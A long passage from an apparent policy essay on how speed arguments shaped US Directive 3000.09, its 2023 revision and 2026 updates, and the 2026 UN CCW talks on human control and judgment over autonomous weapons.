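The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets who completed it earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks. Nobody was tired or frightened, and no superior was waiting for an answer. These omissions could bias the results in either direction. Fear of killing the wrong people might make an officer check more carefully, while exhaustion or fear of an incoming missile might make the officer check less carefully.

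The risk of blame probably makes operators more likely to accept a system's recommendations. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that an operator who overrides a system will be blamed personally if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Participants in the survey experiments faced no consequences for either mistake.

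Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish between time pressure that comes from the threat and time pressure that commanders create by demanding more targets. Their example of the second is Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that its users had only seconds for each decision were probably wrong. A laboratory time limit represents the first kind of pressure reasonably well, but it doesn't reproduce the pressure from a commander who praises the officers with the most approvals.

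### How many seconds does approval add?

None of these experiments gives a figure for the delay that approval adds to a shot. The experimenters chose the 7- and 10-second limits in the aircraft test, and their main result was whether people changed their answers, not how fast. Mitchell and colleagues did measure delay, but in a strike mission against planned targets, where operators could request a later attack time, an option that a ship under missile attack does not have.

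Some of the delay depends on how carefully the person checks. Amoroso and colleagues argue this about nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, someone would have to verify any warning from an AI, and this could use up all the time the AI saved by detecting the launch sooner. They did not measure this effect, and their argument would not apply if the AI saved more time than the check took.

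The delay also depends on the alternative. A veto takes time as well, if the machine has to pause long enough for someone to use it:

*delay added by approval = time taken to approve − length of the veto window*

Suppose a Patriot in automatic mode waits the full 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues describe before firing. An operator who approves the shot after 5 seconds would fire 10 seconds sooner than the automatic mode, and one who takes 25 seconds would fire 10 seconds later. Requiring approval is slower only when the operator takes longer than the automatic mode would have waited, or does not answer.

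A shorter veto window lets the weapon fire sooner but gives the supervisor less time to catch a mistake. The fast sea-skimming missile in the earlier example left a person about 13 seconds, so even a 15-second window would be too long. With a 2-second window, the ship could fire in time, but hardly anyone could find an error and stop the shot.

A supervisor must also choose when to step in. Waiting gives them more evidence about whether the machine is wrong but less time to stop it. Dekker and Woods call this a "dilemma" in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, their study of management by exception in a proposed air traffic system where aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would handle the exceptions. An air-defence operator would face the same dilemma with far less time.

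## How speed entered Directive 3000.09

Governments decide whether a weapon must wait for its operator's approval or can act unless the operator vetoes it. In the United States, the main policy on this is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. In 2009, the Air Force predicted that faster machines would change the operator's role.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, published in 2009, described drone decisions using the OODA loop, a standard military model in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. The planners expected computers to complete this loop in microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions as machines carried them out. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes another passage predicting that drones able to act with little human input "will greatly shorten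 decision time".

Microseconds are a poor measure of the advantage, though. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second moves 0.3 millimetres in a microsecond, and any missile it fires still needs seconds to reach its target. Once software can decide in a tenth of a second, making it faster saves at most another tenth. Nearly all the time saved comes from not waiting for a person, so the advantage depends on how long that person would have taken.

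The planners left it to political and military leaders to decide whether machines should make lethal decisions at all, and who would answer for mistakes. If leaders agreed, commanders would set the degree of autonomy for each type of mission, and the people monitoring the drones could override them instantly. The Air Force also had reasons for automation unrelated to reaction time, such as the hope of needing up to 40% fewer operators for transit flights. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker uses "on the loop" for one pilot managing a fleet of small drones, which would reduce the number of pilots needed while a human still decided on airstrikes. The Air Force replaced the 2009 plan with *RPA Vector* in February 2014.

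### What the 2012 directive required

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* on 21 November 2012. Its stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", in which a weapon hits people or things its operators did not mean to attack. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that could choose and attack targets by itself once activated, even if an operator could override it. A semi-autonomous weapon was one that attacked only the targets or "specific target groups" an operator had selected.

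The Congressional Research Service (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised ones with a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones with a human out of the loop. The match is only rough, because the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to prioritise the selected targets and determine when to fire. An operator could select a formation of tanks and let the weapon determine when to shoot at each one, so the operator would not approve each shot.

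The people in charge of all these weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or name anyone to settle disputes about it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), US officials deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level changes with the surroundings. The article's list of relevant factors includes the time available, the weapon's function and the ways it might fail. Less time can therefore justify less human involvement without changing the rule.

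Horowitz takes appropriate judgment to mean an informed human decision before the use of force, and gives examples of how early that decision can come. A pilot might launch a missile into an area where communications are jammed, and the missile would then find its own target and could not be recalled. In a harder case, a commander might send out an uncrewed aircraft with authority to attack enemy bombers wherever it identified them. In both cases a person has authorised force and is accountable for it, but nobody approves the particular target. Horowitz expects an autonomous tank to need much more oversight, because it could meet so many different situations and targets.

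The directive also limits how long a weapon may take. The weapon must complete its engagement within the period its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. A drone that has not found its target by then may not keep searching without that input. The rule applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

### Senior review and the time-critical exemption

An autonomous weapon that fits none of the directive's exemptions needs approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. In 2012 these were the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to check 11 points, including testing, legality, protection against tampering and the capacity for human judgment. They did not have to check whether an operator would approve each shot. If the military need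 was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive everything except the legal review.

The directive mentions speed in one of its exemptions, which let supervised autonomous weapons be approved without senior review if they were for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". This wording covers both latency and throughput, the two arguments that officers make for weapons such as Phalanx and Aegis. It also closely fits the systems already in service.

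The exemption was also limited to the static defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms, such as ships, and the weapon could not select humans as targets. A gun that shot at incoming missiles qualified, but one that picked out soldiers approaching a base did not, however fast they came. The directive did not forbid the second gun, but its developers would have needed senior approval.

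The directive does not define "time-critical", in seconds or otherwise. A missile that leaves a crew 13 seconds to decide is surely time-critical, but a slow drone that leaves them 100 seconds might be too, if they were busy. The exemption also requires supervision by an operator who can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This requirement is hard to reconcile with the reason for the exemption, since an attack too fast for a human to approve the response may also be too fast for a human to veto it. The word "unacceptable" eases the difficulty a little, because an operator who fails to stop the first mistaken shot might still prevent the next.

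The exemption removes a review by officials in Washington that would take place months or years before any battle. The directive did not require operators to approve shots, so the exemption does not waive such a requirement. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review and allow appropriate human judgment.

For at least a decade, the senior review seems to have gone unused. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Gregory Allen went further in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), writing that no part of the department had even tried to get a weapon through the review. He took this as proof of how demanding the process was. The lack of attempts may equally show that the exemptions covered most of what the services wanted to build.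 When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been reviewed, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems.

### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept senior review and the standard of appropriate human judgment, but changed who can skip senior review.

| Weapon | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only targets an operator selected | Exempt, but on uncrewed platforms it must not choose new targets if communications fail | Exempt if it has no autonomous mode |
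| Supervised defence of crewed bases and platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks | Exempt if it does not select humans | Exempt against materiel targets, even if the weapon is somewhere else on a network |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt against materiel targets |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons, such as jammers, against materiel targets | Exempt | Exempt |
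| Any other autonomous weapon | Senior review, twice | Senior review, twice |

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks, so a supervised weapon defending a drone boat no longer needs prior review by three senior officials, even if the threat is a single slow attacker. The argument from speed is also weaker for a drone boat than for a warship, because waiting too long would endanger a machine rather than a crew. With nobody on board, the supervisor may be far away and have a poorer view of the boat's surroundings. The exemption does not make such a weapon unlawful or untested.

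The word "materiel" replaced the 2012 ban on selecting humans as targets, with much the same effect. Neither wording necessarily protects people inside a target. A crewed speedboat is materiel on an ordinary reading, but sinking it would probably kill the people aboard.

The 2023 text also dropped the 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform be incapable of choosing new targets when its communications link failed. A drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link would still face review, because it would have an autonomous mode, unless another exemption applied. But the department gave up an explicit safeguard against a drone choosing targets when nobody had intended it to.

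Waivers also became a little easier. Any one of four officials can now request one, and the waiver clause no longer exempts legal review from being waived, although another clause still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

Other changes made the policy stricter. Reviewers' checklists grew from 11 points to 14. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside the original approval. A weapon must stay within an intended area as well as an intended time frame. Officials who exempt a weapon must now document the decision, which would at least leave a record of what they had counted as time-critical.

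### The drafters' reasons

Speed probably didn't drive the revision, since Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, doesn't list it among the reasons. He says campaigners thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside it thought autonomous weapons were banned. He also cites improvements in AI, the department's adoption of ethical principles for it, and the requirement to renew directives after ten years. The war in Ukraine had also shown how jamming could cut off remotely piloted weapons.

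The official announcement, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), similarly cites advances in technology and changes in the department and the security environment, and reports that the core of the policy stayed the same. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the new text "a clarification, not a major change". Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 without major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Much of the added text helps officials work out which weapons need review, through a flowchart and a working group they can ask for advice.

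The argument about jamming comes closest to an argument about speed, but jamming is a separate problem. A drone that has lost its link cannot receive approval, however long its operator has to think. Better displays and earlier detection help a hurried crew, but they would not help the drone receive approval. Horowitz expects a war in the Indo-Pacific to be fought without reliable communications, which is why he calls autonomous weapons "increasingly critical".

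Human Rights Watch noticed that the 2023 text had also dropped several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The phrase that Human Rights Watch cites, "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", was about hackers and captors taking over a weapon, so removing it did not reduce the operator's role. The deletion may look significant because the United States has long opposed "control" as a standard in the UN talks.

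The argument that speed influenced the directive is stronger for 2012, although it rests on the text alone. The drafters evidently accepted that fast or massed attacks justified lighter scrutiny. But the phrase "time-critical" occurs only once, and the rest of the document is mostly about testing, training, tampering and responsibility. The exemption looks like an attempt to avoid re-examining defences that navies had used since about 1980, and speed was what those defences had in common.

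### The rule that was never there

Many officers believe that the directive requires a human in the loop. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy gave the military no authority to take humans out of the loop. Two months later General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said something similar about lethal attacks on people. CSIS quotes both and calls Pelini "simply wrong", since the department's policy does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". Defences against drones, Pelini's own field, are among the weapons that can skip even the senior review.

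The belief that the directive keeps a human in the loop has persisted despite corrections. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", a statement printed in full in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The claim is defensible only if the loop includes a commander's decision to send out the weapon or switch it on. It is false if the loop means a single engagement. Human Rights Watch, a critic of the directive, also makes a mistake in its 2023 review, which describes the time-critical exemption as one for semi-autonomous systems. Those systems have a separate exemption.

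Horowitz complains that the myth that human approval is required discourages the services from developing autonomous weapons they are free to develop. If so, some weapons probably have an approval step because their designers thought it was compulsory. Correcting that belief could then remove those steps, even though the policy had not changed.

Developers and armed forces can also choose to keep human approval. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly complete a whole mission on their own, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision to attack. An armed force could drop that step without a change to the directive, though it might then need a senior review.

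### The 2026 order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The first version of the directive had lasted a decade with only administrative changes.

When the memorandum discusses speed, it mainly means how fast the government adopts AI. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and criticizes the bureaucracy that earlier administrations imposed. It does not discuss how many seconds a crew has to respond to a missile. Buying a system faster would not shorten that time, but it could mean less testing, and the crew would then have to catch more of the machine's errors in the same few seconds.

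NSPM-11 does not require approval of each shot either. It requires an unbroken chain of command and AI that people can control. But it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when necessary, so a supervisor with a veto would satisfy the definition.

No revised directive appears to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building the organisation that would use many of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set 1 October 2027 as the date for a new drone command to start operating. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

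A revision could settle some difficult cases. The 2023 glossary says a "specific target group" must be something like a particular formation of tanks, not a type of tank. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The commander had time to choose the target, but the drones took so long to arrive that the choice was out of date.

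The larger gap is software that recommends targets without firing at them. The directive covers weapon systems, so a planning tool that lists targets may fall outside it, even if people approve the list in seconds. The strongest evidence that human approval has lost its value comes from accounts of Israel's Lavender, which is software of this kind. The Pentagon could tighten every rule about autonomous weapons without affecting similar American software.

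### What Congress has tried to add

A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. Gallego (2026) worried that a hasty update could speed up fielding, compress testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. He asked six questions, to be answered by 26 June, about friendly fire, civilian harm and what the Pentagon had told allies, but none about approval of each shot. He also raised the possibility that an enemy might trick a new weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces.

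Congress had already passed a law on waivers. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last. The law also applies to any successor directive, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by rewriting the policy. But a weapon that qualifies for an exemption doesn't need a waiver, so if officials interpreted "time-critical" broadly, this law would not require them to inform Congress.

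In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the next authorisation act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would write the senior review into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would also explain what appropriate human judgment involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets.

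These would be improvements, since the records would show investigators whether a supervisor had any chance to step in. But they are features of a veto, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate language would become law. The same administration's budget request had cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would oversee the testing.

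The boldest proposal is H.R. 9729, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Don Beyer and three colleagues introduced on 16 July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight alone might satisfy the requirement, so even this bill may not require approval of each shot.

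For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This resembles requiring AI models to agree, except that the second opinion cannot come from a model. Such a check would be more likely to catch an error that several models share, although a human analyst reading the same outdated file might still repeat it. The bill's sponsors have already exempted missile defence, which leaves the least time for checking, before anyone has tried the rule in practice.

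Critics still think such rules could lead to deaths. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that swarms of cheap weapons may outpace traditional chains of command and rivals may not accept the same limits. It argues that restraint that only makes American forces slower and more vulnerable could do more harm than good. Whether a check does more harm than good depends on the target. Checking a building's address with a second source may cause no important delay, while the same check on a moving rocket launcher could let it escape.

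### Was there a requirement to erode?

Neither version of the directive required approval of each shot, so neither could have weakened that requirement. Human Rights Watch still had some basis for its 2013 reading that the policy kept a human in the loop for the time being. A lethal autonomous weapon needed either an exemption or the signatures of three senior officials. Without either, a weapon had to be semi-autonomous, with an operator selecting the targets. If no weapon went through the officials' review in the directive's first ten years, operators normally selected the targets for new American weapons outside the defensive exemption.

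The 2023 revision moved that boundary. It exempted supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and also exempted networked defences located away from what they protect. The change is therefore best described as a widening exemption, provided the description includes the stricter rules on modified weapons. The deletion of the safeguard for lost communications comes closest to erosion, but jamming explains it better than speed does, though Horowitz does not give a reason for it. We cannot tell from the directive how often commanders let these weapons fire without approval, because that depends on rules of engagement.

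The exemption could still grow a great deal without any change to its wording. As more bases and ships face swarms of drones, more attacks will count as saturation attacks, and more weapons will qualify. A rule requiring AI models to agree could loosen in the same way if it called for "appropriate" agreement or excused undefined emergencies. To prevent that, its drafters would have to state the quorum, how many seconds are too few, and who must be told when a weapon fires without agreement.

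## How speed was argued in the UN talks on human control

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss rules on autonomous weapons for all armed forces, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its five protocols cover particular kinds of weapon, and many of its 128 parties want to add one on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally three times before the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016.

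### Any state can block a decision

The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among the opponents when a push for a ban failed in December 2021, as Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (2021). Russia has also used the consensus requirement on procedural matters. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules for that year's meeting unless the parties restricted observers.

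Any text adopted through this process reflects what the most reluctant governments will tolerate, which may be far from what most governments want, but it has the consent of the states with the most advanced weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes an exchange about this in September 2025, in which Austria warned that adopting a poor definition just to reach consensus could damage the talks "for decades or even centuries", while the United States was confident that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

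### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The campaign group Article 36 put forward the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" excludes nominal control, such as a veto that an operator has half a second to use, but it does not specify how much control is enough or when someone has to exercise it. Article 36 acknowledged this to the GGE, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, saying that such terms are an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific rules to give it substance.

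The GGE never adopted the phrase. Its draft of July 2024 referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which Article 36 (2024) treated as equivalent to its own wording. By December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft report of July 2026 called for human judgement and control, and dealt with context separately.

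In the GGE's final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, software-generated transcript of the audio, records an afternoon of debate on the change. Israel supported it because the old order could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously while it operates. Pakistan objected that if only the judgment is explicitly human, readers might conclude that "a machine could control itself". Belgium recalled that the old wording was already a compromise for the many delegations that had wanted meaningful human control. During the same week, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event whose title included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

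The order of the words could affect a rule requiring AI models to agree. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed to comply with the law. On that view, a quorum of models might count as control, but it could not supply the human judgment the text also requires.

### Does the text require approval of each attack?

The December 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can recognise, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator", and it sets conditions for using such weapons. If it had required human approval of each engagement, nobody could have used them without that intervention.

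The chair's proposal in the final week comes a little closer to requiring approval. It states that control and human judgment are needed, and that human beings "exercise such control directly or indirectly". They may do so "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the weapon's use will comply with international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight.

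Someone must therefore make a legal decision about the attack, but can do so before switching the weapon on. One attack can include many engagements, so a captain who activates an automatic mode against a group of missiles could plausibly meet this condition without approving any individual shot. Israel still objected that the condition might require a human decision about "each specific use". Norway worried, conversely, that a decision before activation would always seem to be enough. It pointed out that attackers have a legal duty of constant care, so they may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

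The GGE adopted its report by consensus at the end of that session. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, describes the report as requiring control and human judgment and specifying how people exercise them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Another United Nations transcript shows that hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the text not to require constant direct human control. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits a person had authorised beforehand. Türkiye joined the consensus on the basis of that reading, which other governments need not share.

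The chair also explained that the report's description covers a weapon that makes its own choice within a category of targets, but not one that attacks a group of targets that the attack's planners have identified, such as "a particular formation". Directive 3000.09 draws almost the same distinction, so the problem of tanks that scatter before the drones arrive could come up under either text.

In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's affirmation that the law requires human control and judgment, and its restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. But it accuses Russia and the United States, among others, of weakening the text. Neither its account nor the chair's mentions a rule that a person must approve each attack.

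### Seconds to intervene

Singapore made the most explicit argument from speed. Ireland had suggested that people must retain the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice. It gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive "in a matter of seconds", when a person probably could not intervene meaningfully.

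Singapore is right about the hardest cases, since a crew with 13 seconds to stop a missile can do little supervising once the weapon begins to fire. But Norway denied that Ireland's wording demanded constant control. It read the wording to mean that when the law requires a new judgment, someone must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that point. A crew might have no time to reconsider a shot at one missile, yet have several minutes to switch off the automatic mode when an airliner approaches. A rule could require the crew to switch off the mode in that case without requiring them to reconsider each shot.

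Finland raised a different problem, that every weapon has a point of no return after which its operators can no longer abort the attack. It therefore wanted to delete "throughout the operation of the system". However, it added that an autonomous weapon's own software could still call off the attack at any point. Such software could be useful under a rule requiring models to agree, because one model could stop an interceptor that people could no longer reach. This would help only if that model did not share the error that caused the launch.

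In its legal argument, the United States accepted that three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. But it argued that how thorough the assessment can be depends on what is feasible, including "how much time you have". It also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, but only "to the extent feasible". The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" similarly allows less human involvement when there is less time.

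The United States pointed out that feasibility is an established idea in the laws of war. No sensible rule would require a crew to do the impossible, but what is feasible also depends on earlier choices. A navy that buys a short-range radar leaves its crews less time to intervene, and could then argue that doing so was not feasible. The American proposal did not address who is responsible for that choice.

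Sri Lanka similarly warned that armed forces could "easily invoke operational context" to justify less control in a fast-changing battle, and that controlling a weapon "indirectly" could come to mean no more than programming it before a mission. It wanted minimum requirements that no commander could waive, including control in real time. That would protect people on land from a weapon that keeps choosing targets as conditions change. Sri Lanka acknowledged that applying human control in real operations raises practical difficulties, but it did not explain how anyone would exercise real-time control over a gun shooting at a supersonic missile.

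Pakistan did not want precautions alone to count as control, because a commander can take every reasonable precaution with a weapon that nobody can stop. An operator who has a veto but no time to use it is in a similar position.

Several governments that wanted stricter rules worried about delay as well as haste. Ireland and others feared that a long time might pass between a person's judgment and the weapon's attack. If a drone searches for hours, the tanks it was sent to attack may have left and a bus may have arrived. A longer gap therefore weakens human control unless someone checks again. The United States said it appreciated this concern, and offered its proposal on cancelling engagements partly in response.

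### Limits that fit existing air defences

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and has observer status in the talks, wants a treaty but does not seek to abolish automatic missile defence. It told the GGE that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They can do this partly by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long.

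The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two further rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bus carrying soldiers would not qualify, because it might be back in civilian use by the time the weapon struck. A defence that shoots only at missiles would meet both rules. But because the rules only limit what a weapon may attack, they cannot prevent it from mistaking an airliner for a missile. They also would not have helped the pilots whom the Patriots killed in 2003, since their aircraft were military.

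The limits in the December 2025 draft suit a ship's gun fairly well, though states disagreed in September about how strict they should be.

| Limit in the draft | A ship's gun in automatic mode | Dispute in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Preset criteria, mainly for incoming missiles | The ICRC wanted only objects that are military by nature |
| Duration and area | The crew can switch the mode on for one attack, and the gun has a short range | China found these limits too restrictive |
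| Number of engagements | Depends on the size of the attack | Denmark welcomed deleting this limit; Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted it back |
| No significant change to the mission without a human | The gun follows criteria that people have set | Israel and the United States objected; China feared it would imply constant control |
| Timely deactivation | The operator can break off | The United States objected to "timely" and wanted deactivation where feasible |

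The text gives no figures for these limits. The ICRC noted that it set no maximum area or time. It considered the measures a minimum because, it argued, they reflected how armed forces already use weapons, including autonomous ones. Israel, Australia and Canada instead regarded them as tools to use when circumstances called for them.

The limit on engagements would matter most in a saturation attack. A gun that stopped after five missiles would be useless against the sixth unless someone quickly authorised it to continue. Norway had this kind of renewed authorisation in mind, and it need not be slow. The operator in the earlier example, who had time for only six of ten individual decisions, could approve all ten missiles in two groups of five in 20 seconds. The operator would look less closely at each track but could still stop the gun after the first group if engaging it had been a mistake.

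The December draft also does not require a supervisor with a veto. A weapon must be capable of timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A drone that shut itself down after an hour could satisfy this even if nobody could stop it before then. China proposed something similar in September, asking designers to build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". It also called human control a core element of the text, but did not support every limit that would put that control into practice.

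### November 2026: "negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, a five-day meeting in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. By September, 76 states had supported moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, or about 55% of all CCW parties. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that 22 more states had been persuaded, since it includes states that were only open to negotiating.

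A majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegations had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", and later an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to including prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 the text contained neither.

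The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. Løvold, who clearly supports a treaty, calls the result a "non-committal process" that leaves Russia and the United States with a veto. Supporters of the result can point to some progress in the mandates. The parties told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" in December 2021 (United Nations, 2022), asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023 (United Nations, 2025), and have now asked for an instrument.

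Both sides gave mainly legal reasons. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. In den Bosch had told Reuters in March, in a report that ThePrint carried, that some states want new rules because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, which may make it unclear who is accountable.

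The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" in an announcement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control".

Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would not need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind those countries only if they joined.

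### How much did speed matter?

Arguments about speed affected the wording on control more than the decision not to negotiate a treaty. Singapore used the example of incoming missiles to argue against requiring that people remain able to intervene throughout an operation, and the American position explicitly allowed for less assessment when time was short. But the disputes that Løvold reports from November were about words such as "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions", rather than how much time an operator needs.

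The parties could have exempted fast air defence if it had been the main obstacle. The December draft left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and the ICRC's proposals would have allowed automatic weapons to shoot down missiles. An exemption would have met Singapore's concern, but not Russia's. In September, Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. Türkiye opposed using the GGE's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Israel maintained that existing law was sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities.

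American opposition also extends beyond weapons that must react in seconds. In 2024 the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, but the following year it voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US objection to an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. A general distrust of international regulation explains the change better than missile speed, which had not increased enough in a year to account for it.

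Speed may still be a reason for some of the legal objections. A government that expects its rivals to delegate decisions to machines has a reason to avoid any treaty that might slow its own forces, and it doesn't have to state that reason in Geneva. Russia argued in a 2024 working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, which could easily include speed. The decisive bargaining in November also took place in private, and Russia's delegation reportedly said only that it lacked instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations.

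The argument about speed will probably matter more in 2027 and 2028, when the GGE has to draft provisions. The group could require a way to stop a weapon, or require one only where feasible. Under the second rule, a state could comply even if it built a weapon too fast for anyone to stop.

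## Older systems that require machines to agree

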